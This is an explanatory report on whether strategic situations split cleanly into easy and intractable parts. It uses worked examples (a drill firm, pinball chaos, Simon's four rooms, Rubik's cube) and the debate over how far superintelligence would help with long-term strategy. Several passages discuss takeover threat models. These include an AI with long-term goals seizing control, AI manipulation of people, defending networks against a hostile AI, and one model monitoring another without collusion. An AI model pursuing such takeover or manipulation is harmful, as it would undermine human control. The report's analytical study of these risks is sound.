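# Splitting strategic situations into easy and hard parts, and what it means for AI optimisation

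## What it means to split a strategic situation into easy and hard parts

A strategic situation is a decision whose outcome depends partly on the choices of other agents. Chess is the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds elections, wage bargaining, market transactions and arms races. Most of these situations contain smaller questions that vary widely in difficulty. A candidate for office can easily find out how many districts are close, but cannot know what scandal will break in the last week. The question is whether the easy parts can be settled separately, so that one can stop worrying about the hopeless ones.

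Optimisation means searching for actions that score higher on a stated objective, and a person, a firm or an AI system can do it. Whether the easy and hard parts of a situation can be separated cleanly matters most when the optimiser is very strong. If they can, an optimiser far stronger than any person has little left to improve, because people already handle the easy parts well and nobody can handle the hopeless ones. If the parts depend on each other, the same optimiser may gain a great deal by working on all of them at once, or do damage by perfecting one at the expense of the others.

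A current dispute about AI depends partly on this distinction between easy and hard parts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a view, common among heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove whatever slows AI's effects on society. They themselves expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. Such a bottleneck is a part of the problem that better performance on other parts does not ease.

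### A firm with three decisions

A hypothetical firm buys cordless drills from a supplier and sells them under its own name. It has to set a price, negotiate the supply contract and guess what its main rival will launch next.

Suppose the firm sells 20,000 drills a year, minus 100 for every dollar it charges, and pays the supplier $80 a drill. At a price of p dollars, its yearly profit is (p − 80)(20,000 − 100p), which peaks at $360,000 when p = 140 and the firm sells 6,000 drills. This is easy to work out with a spreadsheet. Pricing looks like a separate job that needs only one number from the negotiators, the supplier's price.

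Now suppose the supplier charges only $60 a drill on orders of 6,500 or more. The pricing team hears that drills cost $80 and still wants 6,000 of them. The negotiators hear that the firm wants 6,000 and still get a quote of $80. Each team has done its own job perfectly, and the firm still makes $360,000. Someone who considered both decisions together would order 7,000 drills at $60, sell them at $130 and make $490,000.

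Working harder on one part can even make the overall result worse. If the supplier also offers drills at $50 each on orders of 13,000, negotiators whose bonus depends on unit cost will accept. The firm can then do no better than sell 10,000 drills at $100 each and write off the rest, for a profit of $350,000, less than it made before anyone negotiated.

The rival poses a different difficulty, because its decision to launch may depend on the price it expects the firm to set. Suppose its new drill would take 4,000 sales a year from the firm at any given price. The firm's best response to a launch is to cut its price from $130 to $95, which keeps the order just large enough for the discount. But a rival that foresees a price of $95 may decide not to launch, in which case the firm's best price is still $130.

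The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes acting on a passive world from acting on one that tries to anticipate the action. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider its mass, the slope and the likely damage to the foot. To kick a person down the hill, they have to consider what that person expects and will do in response. According to the same article, a firm can safely ignore its rivals in two kinds of market. Under perfect competition, free entry drives profits to zero, and each firm's output depends only on costs and demand. A monopolist facing many small customers only needs to find its best combination of price and quantity, which is how the drill firm arrives at $140. Both kinds of market are unusual, so most firms can't work out their best price separately from predicting what their rivals will do.

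### Sub-problems and interfaces

Only some parts of a large problem are sub-problems, meaning parts that one can state and judge without considering the whole problem. A chess player who thinks about her next move for an hour makes progress, but she could not sum up in a sentence the half-explored lines and impressions she has gathered. If she asks how good it would be to move her bishop to e5, the whole answer may be "terrible". The bishop question is a sub-problem because its answer is short, counting only what she needs for the rest of the problem.

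That limited information, passing between sub-problems so that their solutions fit together, is the interface. Programmers depend on it. Three teams can each write 300,000 lines of a 900,000-line program, at not much more than the cost of three separate programs of that size, provided that each team needs only a short specification of what the other two parts take in and give out. (Real divisions are seldom that good, and finding the place to cut is work in itself.)

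A Rubik's cube is harder to split into separate tasks than a jigsaw, which is half done when half its pieces are in place. Each of the cube's six faces could be treated as a task, but a beginner who completes the white face soon finds that working on the next colour breaks it. A cube with half its squares in place may therefore be no nearer to a solution.

A short interface is not enough either. The drill firm's interface was a single number, "$80", and relying on it cost the firm $130,000. With the supplier's price list, which is a few lines longer, the pricing team could have found the $490,000 without help. A problem is decomposable when separate solutions to its parts combine into the best answer to the whole. So whether a problem is decomposable depends partly on what the people working on it pass to each other. In a middle case, called near decomposability, the parts interact weakly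 and separate solutions come close to right, at least for a while.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

Headroom is the gap between present performance on a task and the best performance possible. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses three games to sort tasks by how much headroom they have. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess has plenty above human play, and the best program has beaten the best human since 1997. In pinball, no intelligence can plan the next shot once the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back to the flippers.

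*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that headroom can therefore be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. The paper adds that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample headroom.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a short calculation to show why pinball is hard to predict. It models the table as three round disks of radius R, at least a distance L apart, with a ball that bounces between them without friction. Two paths that start almost together strike a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and drift apart on the way to the next disk. Each collision multiplies the gap between them by at least 2L/R, which is 5 when R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm. After 12 bounces, an initial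 error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹² to 2.4 cm, which is enough for one path to hit a disk squarely while the other misses it. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely makes only about four more bounces predictable.

In the forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter fairly objects that the calculation concerns a ball nobody is steering, so it doesn't limit how many points a player can score. Heninger partly concedes this, since the essay describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. There is almost no room to improve at forecasting the ball's path among the disks, but there may be a lot of room to improve at scoring. The three-way sorting is sound as long as it is applied to a specific task rather than a whole game. "Running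 a company" is likewise too broad to place in any of the three classes.

Forecasters sort questions in a similar way. Tetlock and Gardner's *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), which draws on the political scientist Philip Tetlock's large forecasting tournaments, begins with triage. It advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that fall between the "clocklike", where simple rules of thumb come close to the right answer, and the "cloud-like", where even fancy statistical models do no better than chance. Its example of a cloud-like question is who will win a presidential election twelve years away. Nobody in 1940 could have predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, would win in 1952. The 2016 election, seen from March 2015, fell in between because forecasters could at least narrow the field to a small set of plausible contenders.

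That last example has not held up well, as a reader later remarked, because Donald Trump had not even declared his candidacy at that point. Deciding which class a question belongs to is itself a forecast, and Tetlock and Gardner concede that people usually find out how unpredictable something is only after wasting effort on it. They warn against both giving up on predictable questions and labouring over unpredictable ones, and leave the reader to judge which error would be worse in each case.

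Their second piece of advice is to break a single question into its "knowable and unknowable parts". This requires more than triage, which only needs whole questions to differ in difficulty, because the knowable part must also still mean something without the unknowable part.

### Too much computation and missing information

Chess and pinball are hard for different reasons, which people often confuse. In chess all the information is on the board, and a player with unlimited time could work through every continuation. The only obstacle is how many there are. A problem is intractable when it needs more computation than any realistic agent has, at the size and accuracy required. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), notes that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with a procedure whose demands grow faster than exponentially. Walsh adds that much of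 this theory concerns the worst case, and that AI programs often do well in practice with heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time. For some classes of problem, however, no heuristic comes close to a solution.

The path of a pinball is easy to compute. Heninger observes that a straightedge and compass would be enough to trace it, but nobody knows the starting position to enough decimal places. An outcome is unpredictable when an agent could not foresee it with any information it could obtain and any amount of computation. A coin toss may not meet this standard. It is pure chance to the person calling it, but a commenter in the pinball discussion points out that a robot watching through a high-speed camera may be able to work out how the coin will land. An agent can also know the averages when it can't predict the details. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations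 become useless after about ten days, and from then on the historical record for the place and season is the better guide.

An observer may be unable to tell the two kinds of hardness apart. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string. Cryptographers conjecture that for some generators no efficient program can distinguish the output from real randomness with more than a negligible advantage. A program is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. An observer without the seed sees noise and may well conclude that there is nothing to find. But a seed of k bits has only 2ᵏ possible values, and an observer with unlimited computing power could try them all. The obstacle is therefore computation,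 although seeing the seed would remove it at once.

In strategic situations, information is also missing because an opponent has good reason to withhold it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks make the second fatal 10% of the time, and cobras make the third fatal 20% of the time. A pursuer with a gun waits at one of the bridges and will shoot the fugitive if the fugitive chooses that one. The pursuer can also work out any good reason for choosing a particular bridge.

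The solution is to choose at random, which with these figures means taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. The fugitive then survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. If the pursuer also chooses at random with the matching odds, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The calculation takes only a few lines, so extra computing power doesn't help, and the fugitive still doesn't know where the pursuer is. A cleverer fugitive does better only if the pursuer falls into a pattern.

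The drill firm faces all of this when it guesses what its rival will do. Better research might uncover designs the rival has already drawn up, but not decisions it has yet to make. Even if the firm knew everything, a plan covering every price, contract clause and countermove might be too large to compute.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that complex strategic situations rarely divide cleanly into tractable and intractable parts, and that the value of optimisation depends on how far they divide. The intractable parts include anything unpredictable.

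One can accept the second part and reject the first. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to doing so. In *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, he and Ben Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would bring much advantage in long-term strategy. In a reply among *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak says one can "separate out components": a predictable one, which a relatively simple baseline approximates best, and a chaotic one, which is just noise over the long run. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, answers that processes in the world run on many timescales at once and are coupled, so the state a fast process settles into acts as a control on the slower ones.

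Much then depends on how many tasks are in the middle class, which includes chess. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* frames this as a question of whether people have already discovered most of the predictable structure in the world, or whether a stronger mind would find a good deal more.

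## The argument that better optimisation soon stops paying, and the replies

The argument that a stronger optimiser has little to gain fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The situation splits into parts that one can work on separately.
2. Each part is either easy, so that people already do it almost perfectly, or beyond everyone.
3. The payoffs of the parts add up to the payoff of the whole.
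4. Therefore even a perfect optimiser would gain little.

Suppose a situation has an easy part and an unpredictable part. People score 98 out of a possible 100 on the easy part and 50 out of a possible 52 on the unpredictable part. Perfect play would raise their total from 148 to 152, a gain of less than 3%. The unpredictable part may still decide who wins, but an optimiser could improve on people's score there by at most 2 points.

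Adding a part of middling difficulty, where people score 40 out of a possible 90, raises their total to 188. Perfect play would then add 54 points, or about 29%, with 50 of those points coming from the new part. One sizeable part of middling difficulty is therefore enough to defeat the argument, and its defenders have mostly tried to show that long horizons, chaos or computational difficulty rule out such a part.

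### Long horizons

Barak and Edelman's essay of 2022, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, starts from forecasting. The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more skill and data it takes to make the best possible one, and the less even the best one reveals. At some horizon, the error stops growing because the forecast has become no better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather after about ten days. Extra skill is useless from then on. Barak and Edelman think the same happens in economics and in running large organisations, so they expect AI to have a large advantage over people in engineering and a small one, if any, as a chief executive. (They also cite Swedish data in which chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors.)

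A goal is short-term, in their sense, mainly because others can judge the result on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

The essay responds to the fear that an AI system with long-term goals of its own could take control from humanity. Barak and Edelman point out that such a system would be competing with people who have short-horizon AI to write their code, design their proteins and secure their networks, rather than with people as they are today. For the fear to be justified, AI systems with long-term goals would have to be far more useful in several key domains than any without such goals, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would be.

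Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends one for a reason that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decision and later look at whether market share rose. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy, which has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks to it. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can fully explain. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, which is much less predictable than chess, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

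The adviser relies on a short interface, because it has to explain its advice in a few sentences that contain everything the board needs. In support, Barak and Edelman cite theoretical computer science, where checking an answer is typically easier than finding it. Similarly, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it. However, their own example of a queen sacrifice is hard to check, and they offer no way to tell in advance whether a company's best strategy will be too.

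The AI Impacts page on chaos, which Heninger and Johnson also wrote, accepts part of this argument and corrects the rest. Time alone is a poor measure of horizon, because small errors grow at very different rates in different systems. They probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably in the Earth's mantle, and less than a second in a network of neurons. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find and apply well, so the best performance at a long horizon may still demand great skill, even though the benefit of each further increase in intelligence declines.

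Heninger and Johnson also doubt that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. They think Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

The comparison with weather has another weakness. The error in a weather forecast levels off because weather stays within limits, so someone with no forecast for a particular day in May still knows roughly how warm it will be. Wealth and technology have no stable average to return to, or at least have not reached one yet. A decision that speeds up their growth may matter more after thirty years than after one, even if nobody can forecast the details.

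A reader's comment under the essay questions whether scientists and engineers really have short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If AI systems become excellent scientists, they may need to be good at choosing long programmes of work whose value nobody can yet check.

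### Chaos

For forecasting, the premise that some parts are beyond everyone has a mathematical basis. In any chaotic system, as in pinball, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and errors double every d days, the error after t days is ε × 2^(t/d). A forecast that can tolerate an error of at most Δ then lasts for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

If errors double every d days, halving the initial error makes the forecast last only d days longer. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is currently good for ten. Making it good for twenty days takes measurements 32 times as precise. Thirty days takes 1,024 times the current precision, and forty days takes 32,768 times.

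Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. They guess that something similar explains why weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly while the computing power behind it has grown exponentially. Precision also has a limit, because no instrument can remove the uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Even long-run averages are not always predictable. In some chaotic systems they drift, and other systems can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how they start.

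In a strategic situation, the chaotic system that matters most may be the opponent's brain. According to AI Impacts, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would diverge from the original within about a second. An AI system therefore couldn't find the perfect threat or sales pitch by testing thousands of them on a simulated copy of its target. It would have to rely on knowledge of how people tend to react, as human persuaders do.

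That rules out one route to manipulation, but con artists already manipulate people successfully without simulating their neurons. Heninger and Johnson suggest studying the most effective human brainwashing to see how effective manipulation can be, though they had not done so. In an essay that came before the one they wrote with Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuasion or at forecasting political events. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to that earlier essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

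The objection that nobody is steering the ball in the pinball calculation also applies to chaotic systems generally. An error that doubles every second grows from a millimetre to about a metre in ten seconds if left alone. A controller that checks the error every second and pushes it back to a millimetre keeps it within two millimetres, and never has to predict more than a second ahead. Fusion researchers confine violently unstable plasma with fast controllers that aren't especially sophisticated. A pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern cites a maxim usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

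Heninger and Johnson largely accept this. For example, people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust what they do every day. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern the system follows. Heninger and Johnson think there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

The same point weakens the case against the AI chief executive. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI that commits the company to a long and inscrutable plan, but an AI that revised its plan every morning would not need to predict events ten years ahead.

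Steering works only while the controller keeps measuring and correcting the system, because the error starts doubling again once the corrections stop. In a strategic situation, the opponents are steering too, and they can make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random, as the fugitive at the three bridges does. It is also unclear how much of the gain from steering comes from intelligence, since the plasma controller succeeds mostly because it is fast.

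Another objection to the chaos argument is that if unpredictability ruled out ambitious plans, it would rule them out for people too, yet people have flown to the moon. A defender might reply that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, but would then have to explain why it runs out at about the human level, without also implying that human progress is nearly over.

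Gwern makes a related point about brains. A house mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat, but neither seems to be that many times as intelligent. Each extra neuron presumably added less intelligence than the one before, but the total gain was still enough for humans to remake the planet.

### Computational difficulty

Other writers base the premise on computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam uses it to argue against the idea that AI systems will rapidly design better and better successors. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, but exact models of molecules with more than a few electrons are still out of reach. Even with the fastest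 approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the number of particles.

Naam supposes that designing intelligence is equally hard, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. That AI could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be only 19%, and later successors would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. The improvement factors are 2^(1/2), 2^(1/4), 2^(1/8) and so on, each the square root of the one before, and their product approaches 2.

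Naam's real-world example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people use computers to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. That loop has kept performance doubling at roughly constant intervals, with no sudden take-off.

In an earlier wording that Gwern quotes, the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that it could copy itself and get 100%. The current wording avoids this problem but still assumes the AI has a fixed amount of computing power. If the work grows with the square of the intelligence, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last, which an AI system may be able to do if it can obtain more computers.

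Gwern also points out that improvement can level off and still end far above the human level. In Naam's own example, it ends at four times the intelligence of the team that built the first system. Intel is also an odd example of optimisation that soon stops yielding gains, since a constant doubling time is exponential growth. In another reply to Naam, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where nobody knows the individual probabilities well enough to settle the answer.

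The broader complexity argument is that most tasks worth doing are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than everyone else. Gwern replies, like Walsh, that theorems about hardness usually concern the worst case. One of Gwern's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is a standard hard problem, but researchers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. A good approximation is also often enough, and by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

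It may also be possible to change the problem. A warehouse robot that is worse than a person at finding its way around can follow barcodes on the floor.

Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as a computer's speed. How much these matter depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousand times more computation can handle a problem about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with each added item, the same increase allows only about ten more items. In that second case, Gwern's point about faster machines is weak, and a stronger optimiser has to find better approximations or a different problem to solve.

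But the success of approximations also limits how much a stronger optimiser can gain. A route within 0.05% of the best leaves almost no room for improvement on that map. The problem looked hopeless but turned out to be practically easy for people with computers, which is close to what Barak and Edelman would expect. To find a part with much room for improvement, Gwern needs problems where people's existing approximations are poor.

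*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* applies the complexity argument to everyday life. Computer scientists think no method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case. These problems include scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests and planning errands. Ten errands can be done in more than three million orders. In the comments, the post's author mostly agrees with Gwern and claims only that complexity sets a "soft limit" in some circumstances.

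### When small gains decide who wins

The premise that payoffs add up fails in many contests. If the player with the highest total wins the whole prize, one who reliably scores 152 always beats one who reliably scores 148, so an improvement of less than 3% decides who gets it. Gwern's examples include a race won by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning in a business where profits are a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages can also compound over many decisions.

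Luck reduces the value of such an edge in any single contest. If chance typically moves the gap between two players' scores by 50 points, a player with a four-point advantage wins only slightly more than half the time. Whether small gains matter therefore depends on how much of the result is luck and how often the players meet.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's remarks about AI are now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, and that by far the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, write software and work as agents.

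Progress has also been faster than the essay suggested. It predicted that AI would overtake people in fields such as software engineering and hacking "over the next few decades". In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak expected AI's technical capabilities to reach the level of general human intelligence within two to four years. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he describes exponential improvement, most visible in a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The curve may have bent upwards recently, as AI begins to speed up its own development. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, opens with the same kind of graph, showing the length of software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time.

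The essay also gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long horizons. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely get a reward to learn from. With a 10% risk per step, it finishes 35% of the time after 10 steps, but only about 0.5% of the time after 50. This arithmetic still holds, but a system that starts out competent makes fewer fatal mistakes. With a 1% risk per step, it completes 50 steps about 61% of the time. Halving a small risk roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete with the same success rate.

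That is a much larger gain than in chaotic forecasting, where halving the error extends the forecast by only a fixed number of days. But carrying out a long task is a different ability from foreseeing the distant future. METR's graph shows rapid growth in the first ability and gives very little evidence about whether AI can foresee what a market or a rival government will do in five years.

The central argument of the 2022 essay therefore doesn't depend on its remarks about reinforcement learning. Even a software task that takes days is short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense, because others can test the result. The claim about diminishing returns is based on how predictable the world is, which better training methods don't change. A hostile AI system would also still face people who have powerful AI of their own.

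The distinction between an adviser and a chief executive may be harder to maintain. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee human chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. If the human approves every recommendation without being able to check the reasons, the AI is effectively the chief executive.

Barak's later case for optimism relies less on the limits of intelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity could survive a superintelligence with harmful goals, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. The defenders in this argument have superintelligences on their side, whereas those in Barak and Edelman's 2022 scenario were people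 with short-horizon AI. The later argument would therefore work even if intelligence were extremely useful for long-term strategy.

Barak does not discuss the 2022 essay in either later piece. In recent forum comments, Barak still calls the future beyond the next few years "extremely uncertain" and sees no sign that current models have persistent long-term goals of their own. They basically do the task they are given, which is why one copy of a model can monitor another without the two colluding.

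### Whether the parts come apart

Most of this dispute is about how much room for improvement particular tasks have. Even if the sceptics were right about every task, their argument would still depend on the premise that the situation splits into parts, which both sides tend to take for granted.

Suppose Barak and Edelman's defenders are protecting a computer network against an AI system that plans years ahead. To use short-horizon AI, they too have to divide the defence into tasks that an AI system can finish and somebody can grade. They also have to specify what counts as a break-in, which is not easy. If the best defence depends on how all the tasks fit together, people have to supply that part of the strategy themselves.

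Computational difficulty often comes from the connections between parts. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* uses packing for a holiday as an everyday example. With 20 items and no weight limit, packing is 20 separate, easy choices. With a weight limit, the boots are no harder to judge on their own, but whether to take them depends on whether the coat is going, and there are more than a million combinations to consider.

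The scores of 98, 50 and 40 only make sense if someone can score each part on its own. At the drill firm, neither the pricing team nor the negotiators had any room to improve when scored separately, but the firm could have made 36% more.

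## Theory: when one decision-maker's problem splits

Opponents make a problem harder to divide, but many problems are hard to divide even when one person controls every choice. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, contributed much to the theory of these simpler cases. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that complex systems are usually nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are much stronger within parts than between them.

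### Four rooms

Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions inside each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room reaches a single temperature after a few hours, but the whole building takes days to do so.

A smaller version has four rooms in two pairs. A thin partition separates the two rooms of a pair, and at each step a room's temperature moves 0.4 of the way towards its partner's. A thick wall separates each room from one room in the other pair, and across this wall the fraction is only 0.01. No heat enters or leaves the building.

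| Step | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and 10 | 0 and 20 |
| 1 | 21.7 and 18.1 | 8.3 and 11.9 |
| 3 | 19.8 and 19.6 | 10.2 and 10.4 |
| 34 | 17.5 and 17.5 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| 100 | 15.7 and 15.7 | 14.3 and 14.3 |

Within three steps, the two rooms in each pair are at almost the same temperature, about 20 degrees in one pair and 10 in the other. Both pairs then drift towards 15. The gap between the pairs shrinks by 2% a step, so it halves about every 34 steps.

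Someone who ignored the heat crossing the thick wall would predict 20 and 10 degrees for ever. That prediction is wrong by about 0.3 degrees after three steps, 2.5 degrees after 34 steps and 5 degrees in the end. Treating the pairs separately is therefore accurate only in the short run. How long it stays accurate depends on the weak links. If heat crossed the thick wall twice as fast, the gap would halve every 17 steps. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out more generally how the error depends on the strength of the coupling between parts.

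The long run is still manageable. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system. In the four rooms, one thermometer per pair is enough from about the third step onwards, and it no longer matters which room started hotter. A forecaster can solve each pair separately, then solve one small extra problem using one number from each pair.

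Simon thinks the boundaries between a firm's departments work much like the walls. If so, each department can safely plan the next month on its own. But ten-year plans made separately would miss the departments' slow effects on one another, which build up over that time.

### Why the world might come in parts

Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. The main argument for expecting to find them anyway is a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and there is a 1% chance that the phone will ring while a watchmaker is adding any given part. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces, so only about 44 in a million attempts succeed. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so Hora loses only a few parts' work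 when the phone rings.

Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which hardly affects the argument. Similar interruptions occur in evolution. Simon argues that complex things made of stable parts are common because they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

Problems are easier to solve in the same way when partial success is visible. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 10²⁰ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. The click is a very short interface, and it saves so much work because it shows that one dial is right however the other nine are set.

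Simon also points to limits on attention in social systems. People can hold only one conversation at a time, and most roles take up time, so nobody can interact closely with everyone. That limit need not apply to software that can hold thousands of conversations at once. In economics, Simon's evidence is that the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some broad averages. Consumers are an exception, because their spending has strong links to most industries.

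Critics doubt that society divides so neatly. *Complex systems* (2011) points out that labour unions and business lobby groups belong to several systems at once. A lobby group may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's business strategy. According to a later commentary on Simon's paper, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, Simon merely hopes that such cross-cutting connections matter less than the main hierarchy.

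Simon also worries that people may notice mainly the systems they can take apart. An important system without separable parts might escape human observation and understanding because analysing it would take too much memory and calculation. Simon thinks evolution is at least half the explanation for the structure people see, but leaves open how much of the rest comes from this bias in what they notice.

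The watchmaker argument is also weaker for decisions than for objects. Cells and firms had to remain stable as they grew, but price wars and election campaigns did not, so their parts may depend on each other much more than the parts of the firms or political parties involved.

### Two choices that depend on each other

A decision-maker has to choose, unlike rooms, which only exchange heat. Suppose a drill maker is deciding whether to fit a new battery and whether to build a plant to make it. The table gives the firm's profit, in millions of dollars, for each combination.

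| | Old battery | New battery |
|---|---|---|
| No plant | 4 | 1 |
| Plant | 3 | 6 |

The new battery loses the firm $3 million if it has no plant and earns it $3 million if it does. This dependence of one choice's effect on the other is an interaction. Writing U(1,0) for the profit with the new battery and no plant, and the other cases in the same way, its size is

U(1,1) − U(1,0) − U(0,1) + U(0,0) = 6 − 1 − 3 + 4 = 6.

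If the result were zero, the payoffs of the two choices would simply add up, and two teams could settle them separately.

A firm that starts with the old battery and no plant makes $4 million. Changing only the battery cuts profit to $1 million, and building only the plant cuts it to $3 million. Doing both raises profit to $6 million, but a manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get there, however carefully they assess each change.

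An interaction creates a trap when changes that are good together are bad separately. If the four payoffs were 4, 5, 5 and 9, the interaction would still be 3, but each change would be an improvement on its own, so the manager would reach the best combination.

### Subgoals and Rubik's cube

Many problems take a sequence of moves, and a natural way to divide them is into subgoals to achieve one after another. The computer scientist Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how far this works. Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Planning Networks*, who trained a neural network to plan kitchen tasks, use these classes:

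- **Independent** subgoals can go in any order. Someone can wash the apples before or after setting the table.
- **Serialisable** subgoals work in a suitable order, without any need to undo an earlier one. If the apple is in the fridge, opening the fridge comes first.
- **Non-serialisable** subgoals have no such order, and the planner has to work on all of them together.

In intermediate cases, the planner may have to handle a few subgoals together as a block, but it can still handle the blocks in order.

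Rubik's cube is the standard non-serialisable example. Korf (1985) observes in *Macro-Operators* that every published solution temporarily breaks up parts already in place. One reason is that each move affects so much of the cube. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) reports that each quarter-turn changes 20 of the 48 movable coloured squares.

Korf also tested whether progress on the cube is visible, as it is on the clicking safe. A computer found the distance from the solution of all 3,674,160 arrangements of the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. Korf then tried four natural measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation. Arrangements with the same score on a measure were, on average, generally within 10% of 8.76 moves from the solution. The arrangements that looked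 closest to the solution were farther away than average.

The cube is hard only because its parts depend on each other. The player can see every square and knows what every move does. AI strategy may be similar. Even if people could answer all the factual questions, such as who will build the most advanced systems and when, they might still not know how to combine the answers into a plan. Dividing the plan into laws and everything else doesn't simplify it much, because the best law depends on what companies do voluntarily, and what they do depends on the law. A better division separates the technical work of making AI systems safe from the politics of getting people to use safe systems, though the cost of the technical solution still affects how hard it will be to persuade companies to adopt it.

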